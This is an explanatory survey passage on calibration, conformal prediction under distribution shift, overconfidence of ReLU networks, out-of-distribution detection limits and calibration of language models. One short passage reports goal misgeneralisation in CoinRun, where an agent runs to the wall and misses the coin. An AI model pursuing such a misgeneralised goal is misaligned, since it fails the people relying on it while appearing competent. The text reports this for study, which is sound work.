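The guarantee for ordinary calibration depends on three conditions. First, the forecaster must learn the outcome of every round. Suppose no outcomes arrive, and the forecasts over T rounds add up to S. The total error is at least S if every outcome is 0 and at least T − S if every outcome is 1, so it is at least T/2 in one of these cases. The forecaster has the same information in both cases, as in the two-function argument. Methods that adjust prediction sets online, covered in the next section, also need feedback.

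Second, nature must not see the current forecast before it chooses the outcome, although it may know the procedure and all earlier forecasts. A published forecast can break this condition if it affects the event. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win may keep the candidate's supporters at home. If nature can react to each forecast, it can again force an average error of at least 1/2, even if the forecaster randomises. Smooth calibration does not need this condition.

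Third, the game must be long. After eight rounds, Hart's bound on the average error is 50%, and a forecaster can achieve that on any sequence by always announcing 50%.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Suppose the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, where 1 means rain. A forecaster who always announces a probability of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated after every even number of rounds, but the forecasts are useless to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. A forecaster who noticed the pattern would alternate between 0 and 1 and always be right. Checking the odd and even rounds separately, as in multicalibration, would show that the constant forecast is miscalibrated on both.

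This guarantee concerns average error, so it does little to limit the error in any single round. One disastrous round in T changes the average by at most 1/T.

After a change in the inputs, the forecaster may make confident errors for a while before adapting, like the retrained systems in Christiano's argument. The game doesn't involve the inputs, so a forecaster who never looks at lung scans can still give calibrated probabilities that a system has read them correctly.

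### Passing a test without knowledge

The minimax proof applies to many other tests of forecasters. Consider any test that takes T forecasts and outcomes and returns "pass" or "fail". Suppose that, whatever random process produces the outcomes, a forecaster who knows the process and announces its probabilities, rounded to a grid, passes with probability at least 95%. Then for any way of choosing outcomes without regard to the forecasts, some forecasting strategy passes with at least that probability. By the minimax theorem, a single randomised strategy passes with probability at least 95% on every sequence, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can use it.

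Sandroni published a result of this kind in 2003. *Calibeating* (2022) lists it among the generalisations of the minimax proof, along with 2008 papers by Olszewski and Sandroni and by Shmaya. Economists call the tests covered by these results manipulable.

A stricter test does not solve the problem, because it can also fail an expert who knows the true probabilities. For example, a test could require a mean squared error below 0.1. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, the constant forecast of 1/2 has an error of 0.25 and fails. But if the outcomes are fair coin flips, the expert also forecasts 1/2 and fails with the same error. In general, if an ignorant forecaster has no strategy that passes with probability at least 95% on every sequence, then for some process even the expert passes with probability below 95%.

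A pass is therefore weak evidence of knowledge if the forecaster may be using such a strategy. Even if the expert always passes, the ignorant forecaster passes with probability at least 95%, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of expertise by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A frozen predictor, by contrast, cannot adjust its forecasts in response to the test outcomes. If it is calibrated on fresh examples, it must contain some information about P, but this may be no more than the average frequency of the outcome. Comparing the accuracy of two forecasters on the same sequence can be more informative than testing their calibration, as with the constant and alternating forecasts for 0, 1, 0, 1.

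Calibration makes forecasts easier to use. Foster and Hart (2021) describe a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were not calibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than the forecasts suggested. When the retailer switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers adjusted.

Foster and Hart also argue that good calibration among real forecasters should not be surprising. The news site FiveThirtyEight had given about a 10% chance to 107,962 events by June 2019, and 9% of them happened. They suggest checking whether such forecasters' new errors tend to offset old ones, as they would under forecast hedging, but do not claim that the forecasters hedge on purpose.

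## Conformal prediction: sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's output into a set of answers, such as "between four and ten days", that is large enough to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This rate is called the coverage. The forecasters in the last section stayed calibrated by learning every outcome, but this guarantee doesn't require such feedback, which many predictors don't get once they are in use. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the theory in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The method works with any predictor and needs only a batch of labelled examples, but those examples and the new input must come from the same source.

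### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a hospital uses a network to predict how many days each patient will stay, and accepts a miss rate of 10%. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, has four steps.

1. Train the network on part of the labelled data and set aside 99 other patients for calibration.
2. Give each of the 99 patients a score that measures how badly the true answer fits the prediction. Here the score is the difference between the predicted and the actual number of days, ignoring the sign.
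3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n calibration examples and a miss rate of a, the rank to take is (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, return every answer whose score would be at most the threshold. If the threshold is 3 days and the network predicts 7, the set runs from 4 to 10 days.

For classification, a label's score can be 1 minus the probability the network gives it. The set then contains every label whose probability is high enough, and it is empty if no label qualifies. With eight calibration examples and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score. There are only eight scores, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label.

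### The rank argument

Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although the cards are not independent.

If the 99 calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, their 100 scores are too, because the network never trained on any of them. If there are also no ties, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true answer exactly when that score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score is among the lowest 90 of the 100, which has probability 90/100. In general, the coverage is between 1 − a and 1 − a + 1/(n + 1), and ties can only raise it.

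The argument doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. A poor network makes larger errors, so its threshold is higher and its sets are wider. Even a network that returns random numbers reaches 90% coverage, with sets too wide to be useful.

### What the 90% averages over

The probability in the rank argument covers the draw of the calibration patients as well as the new patient. An unlucky calibration sample gives a threshold that is too low for every later patient. If patients are independent draws from P, about 6% of samples of 99 give a true coverage below 85%. But with 9,999 calibration patients, the true coverage is almost always between 89% and 91%.

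The coverage guarantee is an average over inputs, and more calibration data does not change that. Suppose a tenth of lung scans come from portable machines, and the true labels of these scans always have higher scores than those of other scans. With a 90% target and a large calibration set, the threshold falls near the boundary between the two groups' scores. Coverage is then about 90% overall, but close to 100% on ordinary scans and close to 0% on portable ones.

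A hospital that knows about the problem can calibrate the portable scans separately, and the rank argument then holds within that group. As with multicalibration, the coverage guarantee applies only to the groups that someone checks.

Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can guarantee 90% coverage at every single input, for every distribution P, and still give useful sets if each individual input has probability zero. The reason resembles the two-function argument. For any input x and any possible answer y, there is a region around x so small that the labelled examples almost certainly miss it. If every input in that region had the answer y, the guarantee would require the set at x to contain y with probability at least 90%. But the data would almost certainly look the same, so the set must contain y about that often in the original situation too.

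This applies to every y, so with 1,000 possible labels, the set at x must contain about 900 of them on average. If the answer can be any real number, the expected length of the set is infinite.

In *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) considered a weaker requirement, such as 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the inputs. Lowering the overall miss rate to 1% meets this requirement, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, the misses affect at most a tenth of it. They proved that no method can do essentially better, so even the weaker requirement leads to very wide sets.

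### Coverage after a shift

A shift from P to Q breaks exchangeability, since the calibration examples come from P and the new one from Q. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions, which here include answers as well as inputs. Once the threshold is fixed, "the set contains the true answer" is one such event, so coverage can fall by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.15, coverage of 90% can fall to 75%. If Q produces only inputs that P cannot, the distance is 1 and the guarantee is lost.

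Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured such a loss in *C-GRPO*, a paper on saving computation when training language models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, and used 200 other GSM8K problems for calibration. The model answered each problem several times, and its answers were added to the prediction set, starting with the most frequent, until their combined share reached the threshold. The target coverage was 88%.

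| Test questions | Estimated distance from GSM8K | Lower bound | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Algebra problems | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Competition maths | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Coverage stayed above the bound each time, but this is weaker support than it looks because Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the distances from a few features of the questions. These included how often the model solved them and how many words they shared with the calibration questions. A distance based on a few features cannot exceed the full distance, so the true bounds may be much lower. Computing the bound also requires already knowing how far apart the two distributions are.

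Coverage can fall much further. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrated image classifiers for 80% coverage, then changed the appearance of the test images and added noise. At the strongest setting they report, coverage was 23.9% on handwritten digits and 30.0% on small photographs. The digit sets contained 0.41 labels on average, so at least 59% of them were empty. Anyone who noticed the empty sets would have been warned of a problem. But they could have learned how large the sets needed to be, about 5.5 of the ten digits for 80% coverage, only by calibrating on labelled examples of the altered images.

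Siahkali and colleagues avoided the need for such labels by calibrating on the altered images with the classifier's own predictions as labels, replacing low-confidence predictions with random labels. At the strongest setting, this raised coverage to 52.5% on digits and 78.4% on photographs. Their theoretical lower bound assumes that the classes stay equally frequent and that the images in each class move by at most a fixed distance.

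### Reweighting the calibration scores

Under covariate shift, weighting the calibration scores by a known density ratio restores the guarantee. Each score's weight is the density ratio at its input, and the new input's weight is calculated the same way. The threshold is the smallest calibration score for which the scores at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight, where the total includes the new input's weight.

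The new input's score is unknown, so its weight counts as if the score were infinite. Suppose all 99 calibration inputs have weight 1 and the new input has weight 12. The calibration scores then hold 99/111, or 89%, of the total weight, so no finite threshold reaches 90% and the set must contain every answer. If the new input's weight is 11 or less, a finite threshold exists.

An input outside the support of P has an infinite density ratio, so its set always contains every possible answer and is useless. Reweighting also requires an accurate ratio, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors from estimating it from data. If the relation between inputs and answers changes too, as Siahkali and colleagues allow in their image experiments, even the correct density ratio generally doesn't preserve the guarantee.

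### Eight tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested conformal prediction on sales orders from before and during the pandemic. In each of eight tasks, a model filled in one field of an order, such as the payment terms. Lee trained the models on orders from before February 2020, calibrated them for 90% coverage on half of the orders from February to July 2020, and tested them on later orders. The models were boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees trained one after another. Lee repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds, and the table gives the averages.

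| Field to predict | Possible labels | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms of the order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Delivery terms of the item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
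| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |

Chance in the calibration sample cannot explain these falls in coverage, because every calibration set had more than 35,000 examples. For shipping conditions and sales group, the models relied most on the sales document number, and nearly all of its values in the test data were new. On the tasks where coverage fell most, the models became more confident and their prediction sets shrank. In a comparison using only data from 2018 and 2019, the falls in coverage were 6 to 143 times smaller.

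Three standard tests for a change in the inputs raised an alarm on all eight tasks, including the one whose coverage stayed at 99.9%. The strength of the alarm had almost no relation to the loss of coverage. Lee proposes checking how much a model depends on its most important feature. Across these eight tasks and eight others, this dependence had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the fall in coverage. The check can be done before deployment, but it wrongly flagged the sales office task and missed a dataset of network attacks on which coverage fell by 16 points on average. The check was also much less informative for neural networks than for boosted trees.

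### Adaptive conformal inference

If the true answers arrive after each prediction, the predictor can correct its threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès proposed such a method, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. It replaces the fixed miss rate a in the threshold formula with a level a_t that changes after every round:

a_(t+1) = a_t + g(a − Z_t),

where Z_t is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and g is a step size. A lower level gives a larger set. With a = 0.1 and g = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. At a level of 0 or below, the set contains every answer, and at 1 or above it is empty.

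The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Starting from a₁ = a and adding up the updates over T rounds with M misses gives a final level of a + g(aT − M). This level is always above −g, because the set cannot miss once the level is 0 or below, and a single miss lowers the level by less than g. Rearranging gives

M/T ≤ a + (a + g)/(gT).

With a = 0.1, g = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the miss rate is at most 0.1 + 0.11/10 = 11.1%, or 111 misses. A larger step tightens the bound, to 10.2% for g = 0.1, but each miss then moves the level by 0.09, so the set sizes fluctuate more.

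The bound holds on every sequence, even one chosen by an opponent who sees each set in advance. Ordinary calibration is impossible against such an opponent, but a conformal predictor can always return the set of all possible answers, which cannot miss. This option also makes the bound alone weak evidence that the sets are informative. A predictor that returns all possible answers in nine rounds out of every ten and the empty set in the tenth has a miss rate of exactly 10% on every sequence.

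The bound also allows consecutive misses. Starting from a level of 0.1, twelve misses can occur in a row before the set contains every answer. After a long run of successes, the level is higher, so the run of misses can be longer.

On the pandemic data, the method raised coverage by 47.5 percentage points for shipping conditions, 60.0 for payment terms and 71.8 for sales group. But the sets for sales group grew to between 74% and 89% of the 459 labels. Lee judged only the sets for shipping conditions still usable, and these contained about 30% of the 45 labels.

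### Miss probabilities at every step

The bound on adaptive conformal inference applies to misses that actually occur, but a set can have a high probability of missing and still contain the answer by luck. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) therefore studies the probability that a set misses, given everything known when the predictor issues it. Ideally, this probability would stay at or below a in every round.

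Fang proves that this is impossible with bounded sets unless we assume something about the shift. For any method that returns a bounded set in round t, and any small number ε, there is a process that looks the same up to and including the input of round t, but under which that set has a miss probability of at least 1 − ε, with probability at least 1 − ε.

The proof relies on the method having to output its set before the answer is revealed. Because the set is bounded, there is a number K such that the set lies between −K and K with probability at least 1 − ε. If the distribution shifts in round t so that the answer is K + 1, the set misses it with at least that probability. The shift could not have been predicted from the earlier data. This is the same argument as for real-valued targets outside the training support, with the next round in place of the unfamiliar input.

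One such failure adds at most 1/T to an average over T rounds, so averages are easier to control. Under any shift, Fang's method keeps the running average of the miss probabilities, taken from the first round, at or below a in all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. It adjusts the level as in adaptive conformal inference, but adds a statistical margin to the count of misses and keeps a reserve large enough to absorb one more failure at any time.

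Because of the reserve, the method must return every answer at the start. A certain miss in round t adds 1 to the sum of the miss probabilities, which may be at most a · t. With a = 0.1, no method can safely return a bounded set before round 10. For δ = 0.05 and one of the margins Fang considers, the method returns every answer for the first 41 rounds.

Fang tested the method on 500 simulated series of 10,000 rounds, with a target of 5% and sudden changes after rounds 4,000 and 7,000. Under ordinary split conformal prediction, the running average rose to about 8% after the changes. Adaptive conformal inference kept the share of actual misses near 5%, but the average miss probability exceeded 5% at some point in almost every series. The new method kept that average below 5% in every series. With its most adaptive margin, the average peaked at 3.9% in a typical series, so the sets were somewhat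 larger than necessary.

An average since the first round can hide a recent deterioration, so a user may prefer an average over a recent window. Fang proves a guarantee for these averages too, but it is useful only if the window grows fast enough. The margin needed to infer miss probabilities from misses grows at least like √T, while the number of misses allowed in a fixed window stays the same. With a fixed window of 500 rounds and a 10% target, the method eventually returns bounded sets in at most 50 of every 500 rounds, and sets containing every possible answer in the rest.

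### Certifying a minimum answer rate

A user may prefer a system that gives single answers and refuses difficult inputs. The relevant measure is then selective risk, the share of the system's answers that are wrong. A system can keep this share low by refusing almost everything, so an operator may also require it to answer a minimum share of inputs.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study in *Certify or Refuse* when data can certify both promises under covariate shift. The procedure receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either certifies a rule for choosing which inputs to answer or declines to certify any. A valid procedure has a probability of at most δ of certifying a rule that breaks either promise. The result depends on the information the procedure has about the density ratio.

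If the ratio is known, the only other requirement is enough data. The amount depends on the gap between the required answer rate and the highest rate achievable at the permitted risk. A gap half as large requires about four times as many labelled and unlabelled examples.

If the procedure is given only an upper bound B on the ratio, and B is 2 or more, no amount of data is enough. Liu and colleagues prove this for an operator who requires answers to at least half the inputs and allows at most half the answers to be wrong. For every valid procedure with δ of at most 1/8 and every sample size, there is a case in which both requirements could be met with a margin, but the procedure declines at least half the time.

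Suppose a predictor is right on half of the training inputs, with no visible pattern in which half, and inputs almost never repeat. Q might produce only the inputs that the predictor gets right, or only those it gets wrong. In both cases Q produces each of these inputs twice as often as P does, so the density ratio is at most 2. The labelled examples look the same in both cases, and so do the unlabelled inputs, because none of them appears among the labelled examples. A valid procedure must almost always decline in the second case, so it must do the same in the first, where every answer is right.

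Certification becomes possible again if the operator lists in advance a fixed number of cells, such as hospitals or age groups, and the density ratio is constant within each one. The procedure can then estimate one ratio per cell, but this requires more data. If the ratio varies within a cell and is correlated with the errors, the certificate can be wrong, and the procedure cannot detect this from the inputs alone.

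In simulations with 1,024 settings, the procedure could certify a rule in 583 settings when it used the true ratios, but in only 8 when it used ratios estimated by cell. Liu and colleagues found no violated guarantees among these certificates, while a simpler method that treated its estimates as exact violated its guarantees significantly more often than allowed in 662 settings. When they tested the procedure on a real question-answering system, with labelled questions about Wikipedia articles and unlabelled ones about news stories, it did not certify any rule.

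## Confidence scores of neural networks and language models on unfamiliar inputs

A network computes its confidence score from the input along with its answer, so the score doesn't require labelled examples from the same source as the new input, as conformal prediction does. In a common type of network, the score tends towards 100% as the input moves away from the training data, so the low score that engineers often treat as a warning of an unfamiliar input may not appear.

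### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classification network gives each class a score, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

With two classes, a neural network's softmax confidence depends only on the gap between the two raw scores and equals 1/(1 + e^(−gap)) for the class with the higher score. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Training widens the gap in favour of the correct label on the training examples, but it doesn't limit the gap on other inputs.

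### Confidence far from the training data

A ReLU network alternates linear steps with the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence as close to 100% as desired.

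1. Each unit of the network is either on (it passes its number along) or off (it outputs zero). For a fixed pattern of on and off units, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so the network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with linear scores in each. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it.
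2. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α. The points αx lie on a straight ray. A ray that leaves a convex region cannot return to it, so from some point on it stays in one region for good.
3. In that region, the score of class k is c_k·α + b_k for some constants c_k and b_k. The gap between the class with the largest c_k and any other class therefore grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax turns the growing gap into a confidence that approaches 100%.

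Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits equals α, the factor by which the input is scaled. The confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. If the inputs are blood measurements, someone might scale them by 10 by entering them in the wrong unit, and the network would then assign 99.995% confidence to a classification based on values no patient could have.

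The proof requires that no two classes have the same linear part in the final region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. Temperature scaling only delays the effect. With a temperature of 10, the confidence in the example reaches 99.3% at α = 50 instead of α = 5. Refusing to answer below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because the network's confidence on these inputs is above it.

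Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on four image collections. They multiplied random-noise images by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for the other collections. After they moved the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

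### Lowering the confidence

One fix is a Bayesian last layer. The network keeps a probability distribution over final-layer weights that fit the training data, instead of a single value for each weight, and averages its confidence over that distribution. In the example, suppose the gap is wα, where the weight w is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. As α grows, the average gap grows, but so does the uncertainty about it. The averaged confidence is about 70% at α = 1 and 82% at α = 5, and it never exceeds 84%, the probability that w is positive.

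This limit depends on the spread of w and can still be far too high. If the correct label at α = 5 is the other class, the network gives the wrong answer with 82% confidence instead of 99.3%.

Another option is to use a radial basis function network, in which each training example contributes to the scores by an amount that shrinks rapidly with its distance from the input. Far from all the examples, the scores are nearly equal, so each of K classes gets a confidence near 1/K. Hein and colleagues give a distance at which this happens. For example, with ten classes, a decay rate of 1 and a total weight difference of 10, every class has a confidence between 9% and 11% once the nearest training example is at least 2.2 units away.

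They also tried to lower the confidence of ordinary networks through training. Half the images in each training batch were noise, and the training penalized the network for being confident on them. A stronger version first altered each noise image, by up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object.

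| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten kinds of object | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Other kinds of object | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The error rate on the ten familiar kinds of object stayed between 8% and 9%, so lowering confidence on noise did not make the networks noticeably less accurate on them. But training on noise did not affect confidence on photographs of other objects, which look much more like the training data than noise does. The theorem still applies to these networks. A median scaling factor of 45 brought the most carefully trained one to 99.9% confidence, compared with 8 after ordinary training.

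All these methods change a network's confidence without adding information about the target function. A network trained to give low confidence on COVID scans may still label every one of them "normal".

### When unfamiliar inputs cannot be detected

A separate detector could decide whether an input is familiar before the network answers. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending a 2022 conference paper) studies when a learner can find a good detector from familiar examples alone, given that an unknown share of the inputs it later receives comes from an unfamiliar distribution. The paper defines detection as learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest in its hypothesis class as the training data grow, at the same rate for every allowed combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

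Detection of unfamiliar inputs is not learnable if their distribution can overlap with the familiar one and the set of candidate rules includes some that are perfect on familiar inputs and others that are perfect on unfamiliar ones. When there is only one familiar class, a set meets the second condition if it includes the rules "everything is familiar" and "everything is unfamiliar".

Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unfamiliar ones from 0.5 to 1.5, so half of each kind falls between 0.5 and 1. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that accepts inputs in this range as familiar misclassifies 5% of all inputs, and one that rejects them misclassifies 45%. If 90% of inputs are unfamiliar, the first detector misclassifies 45% and the second 5%. The training data are the same in both cases. Any single detector's error rates in the two cases add up to at least 50%,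 so its error rate is at least 25% in one of them, although a detector chosen for that case could achieve 5%.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. If the familiar inputs are odd numbers and the unfamiliar ones are even, a threshold rule must treat almost all neighbouring numbers alike, so accepting more familiar inputs generally means accepting more unfamiliar ones too. Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is unlearnable for any class of rules that has a finite VC dimension, includes a rule to reject any given input, and has no limit on how many inputs a single rule can accept. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension is enough to make a class learnable.

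For fully connected networks, detecting unfamiliar inputs that do not overlap with familiar ones is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a detector with enough capacity can reject everything it has not seen in training, and with enough data it will have seen nearly all the familiar inputs. The number of possible images is finite but far too large for this to work.

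Fang and colleagues also show that if there are only finitely many possible training distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule is nearly the best both on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution allowed. This condition can hold when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several negative results become positive if the amount of data needed may depend on the distributions. A developer is then guaranteed to succeed eventually, but no sample size fixed in advance works for all cases.

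Detectors can also miss an important change because everything in the input looks familiar. In the video game CoinRun, the player must collect a coin. If the coin is always by the right-hand wall in training, a system may learn to run to the wall and will keep doing so when the coin is elsewhere, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In experiments with CoinRun and a maze game, elaborate detectors were ineffective at spotting this failure. A simple rule of asking for help when a level was taking a long time did better.

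### Temperature scaling in language models

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it uses softmax to give every possible next token a probability. Developers can use these probabilities as confidence scores, or ask the model to state its confidence in words. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 paper by Ovadia and colleagues for the observation that confidence that is reliable on the training distribution may become unreliable after a shift. Recent measurements on language models are consistent with this, but the size of the effect varies greatly.

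Language models are often reasonably calibrated after their initial training on text, and become overconfident when developers train them further to give answers people prefer. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tried to correct this in four open models from 2023 and 2024 by fitting a temperature, a number that rescales a model's confidence. When they fitted it on the same kind of multiple-choice questions as the test, the calibration error was between 2% and 6%. When they fitted it on general instructions instead, the error fell for two models, compared with no correction, and rose for the other two, from 17.8% to 25.1% in the case of Llama-3.1.

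Jin and colleagues proposed retraining the models to spread their probabilities more evenly while still fitting the training answers. Retraining on general instructions reduced the error of all four models to between 3.8% and 10.5%, but the results for Llama-3.1 and Mistral varied considerably between runs. When training and test questions matched, temperature scaling was better for every model.

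### Stated confidence in newer models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence directly by giving 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered four categories, with 50 in each: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, looking up a word in a well-known text, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. For each question, the model chose one of four options and stated the probability that its choice was right.

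The main measure was the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses at random and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 8.6% |
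| One human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 34.4% |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Larger models were usually better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. On the unknowable questions, the strong models stated about 25% confidence but were right more often than that, perhaps because some of the options gave the answer away.

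The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones. The comparison with people is weak because it relies on a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did not compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones, so their results describe calibration on difficult questions, not how it changes after a distribution shift.

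### Language models after a shift

Finlay and colleagues measured such a change. Their method, CALIBER, trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before working on a problem, the model states the probability that it will succeed, and training compares this with the share of its attempts that are right. After answering, it states the probability that its answer is right, and training compares this with whether the answer was right. They trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. The table shows the calibration error after training only for correct answers and after training with CALIBER.

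| Test questions | 7B, answers only | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, answers only | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 21.1% | 2.8% | 16.2% | 2.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 60.9% | 9.3% | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| Trivia | 31.7% | 8.2% | 41.8% | 11.1% |
| Short factual questions | 78.9% | 29.6% | 94.2% | 39.9% |

CALIBER gave much better confidence scores on all the question sets, and the larger model was almost as well calibrated on science questions as on maths. On the short factual questions, both models were right only about 5% of the time, and their confidence was still off by 30 to 40 points on average. Another training method, which uses a single confidence score and a mixture of the two targets, did slightly better on these questions with the larger model, with an average error of 37.4%.

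CALIBER's confidence scores did not always distinguish right answers from wrong ones well. For the 7B model on science questions, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 58.5% of the time, where 50% is chance. The smaller model is based on Command R7B, from December 2024, and the larger on North Mini Code 1.0. Both are small by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to leading models.

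*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents BASC, a method for calibrating confidence without correct answers. BASC collects two responses to each calibration question and records whether they agree. It learns to predict agreement from the model's internal state, then adjusts the predictions on further questions so that they match the observed rate of agreement. A simpler version adjusts the token probabilities directly. Once calibrated, both versions need only one response per question.

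The tests covered nine small open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Nemotron families, mostly from 2025. The shifts were between groups of languages, between two collections of maths problems, and between three collections of general and science questions. The table gives the average calibration error with respect to correct answers. The question-answering tests included only some of the models.

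| Confidence | New languages | New maths problems | New question collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 13.5% | 10.1% | 29.0% |
| Stated by the model | 17.5% | 13.5% | 39.8% |
| Token probabilities, adjusted | 8.1% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| BASC with learned score | 7.6% | 9.5% | 15.7% |

Without a shift, the learned score had an error of 4.6% on maths and 11.9% on the question collections, so it kept part of its calibration. The adjusted token probabilities lost more, as their error on maths rose from 4.5% to 14.0%, which is worse than with no adjustment. Temperature scaling also did worse than no adjustment on two of the older models.

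Zollo and colleagues prove that BASC becomes calibrated to the rate of agreement as the calibration data grow, but they note that this guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. Even without a shift, the guarantee doesn't cover correctness, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Calibration and invented facts

Language models also invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. A court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited invented cases they believed were real. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that calibration can cause such errors even under ideal training conditions.

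Suppose each document in a training corpus states one person's birthday, and 20% of the documents are about people who appear nowhere else. If we remove a random document, there is a 20% chance that its fact is missing from the rest of the corpus. A new document from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of stating a fact absent from the corpus. This probability is called the missing mass.

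A model's generated text is calibrated if, for each group of statements to which the model gives the same probability, the group's total probability matches how often its statements occur in real text. Birthdays the model has not seen make up 20% of real documents, so a calibrated model must devote about 20% of its output to such birthdays. The model has no information about these people, and only one of 365 dates is right for each, so about 364/365 of these statements are false, or 19.9% of the whole output. The facts that appear exactly once in the corpus indicate how common unseen facts are.

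*Innovation* (2026) restates the assumptions behind the theorem. One is that true statements are sparse, meaning that at most K of the |U| unseen statements are true, where K is much smaller than |U|. Another, called Regular Facts, is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the corpus. A weaker version lets these probabilities differ from their average by a limited factor. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but sums do not, because a model that has learned to add can work out sums it has never seen.

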